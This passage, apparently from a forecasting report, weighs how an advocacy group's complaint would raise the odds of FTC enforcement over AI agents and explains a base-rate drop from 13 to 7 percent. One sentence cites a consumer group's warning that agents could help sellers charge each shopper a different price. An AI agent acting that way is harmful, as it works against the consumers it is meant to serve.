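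A formal complaint from an advocacy group would be a smaller sign, raising the forecast by perhaps 3 points. The FTC's first cases over Facebook's privacy settings and Amazon's recordings of children both followed such complaints. Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* already warns that agents could help sellers set a different price for each shopper, because agents get more data and access than earlier software but bear less responsibility.

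The last row of the table follows from the formula. By mid-2027, e-cigarettes would also have left the group of past cases still without enforcement, and only one of the remaining 14 would reach enforcement before the deadline. The starting figure would therefore fall from 13 to 7 percent even without any news.
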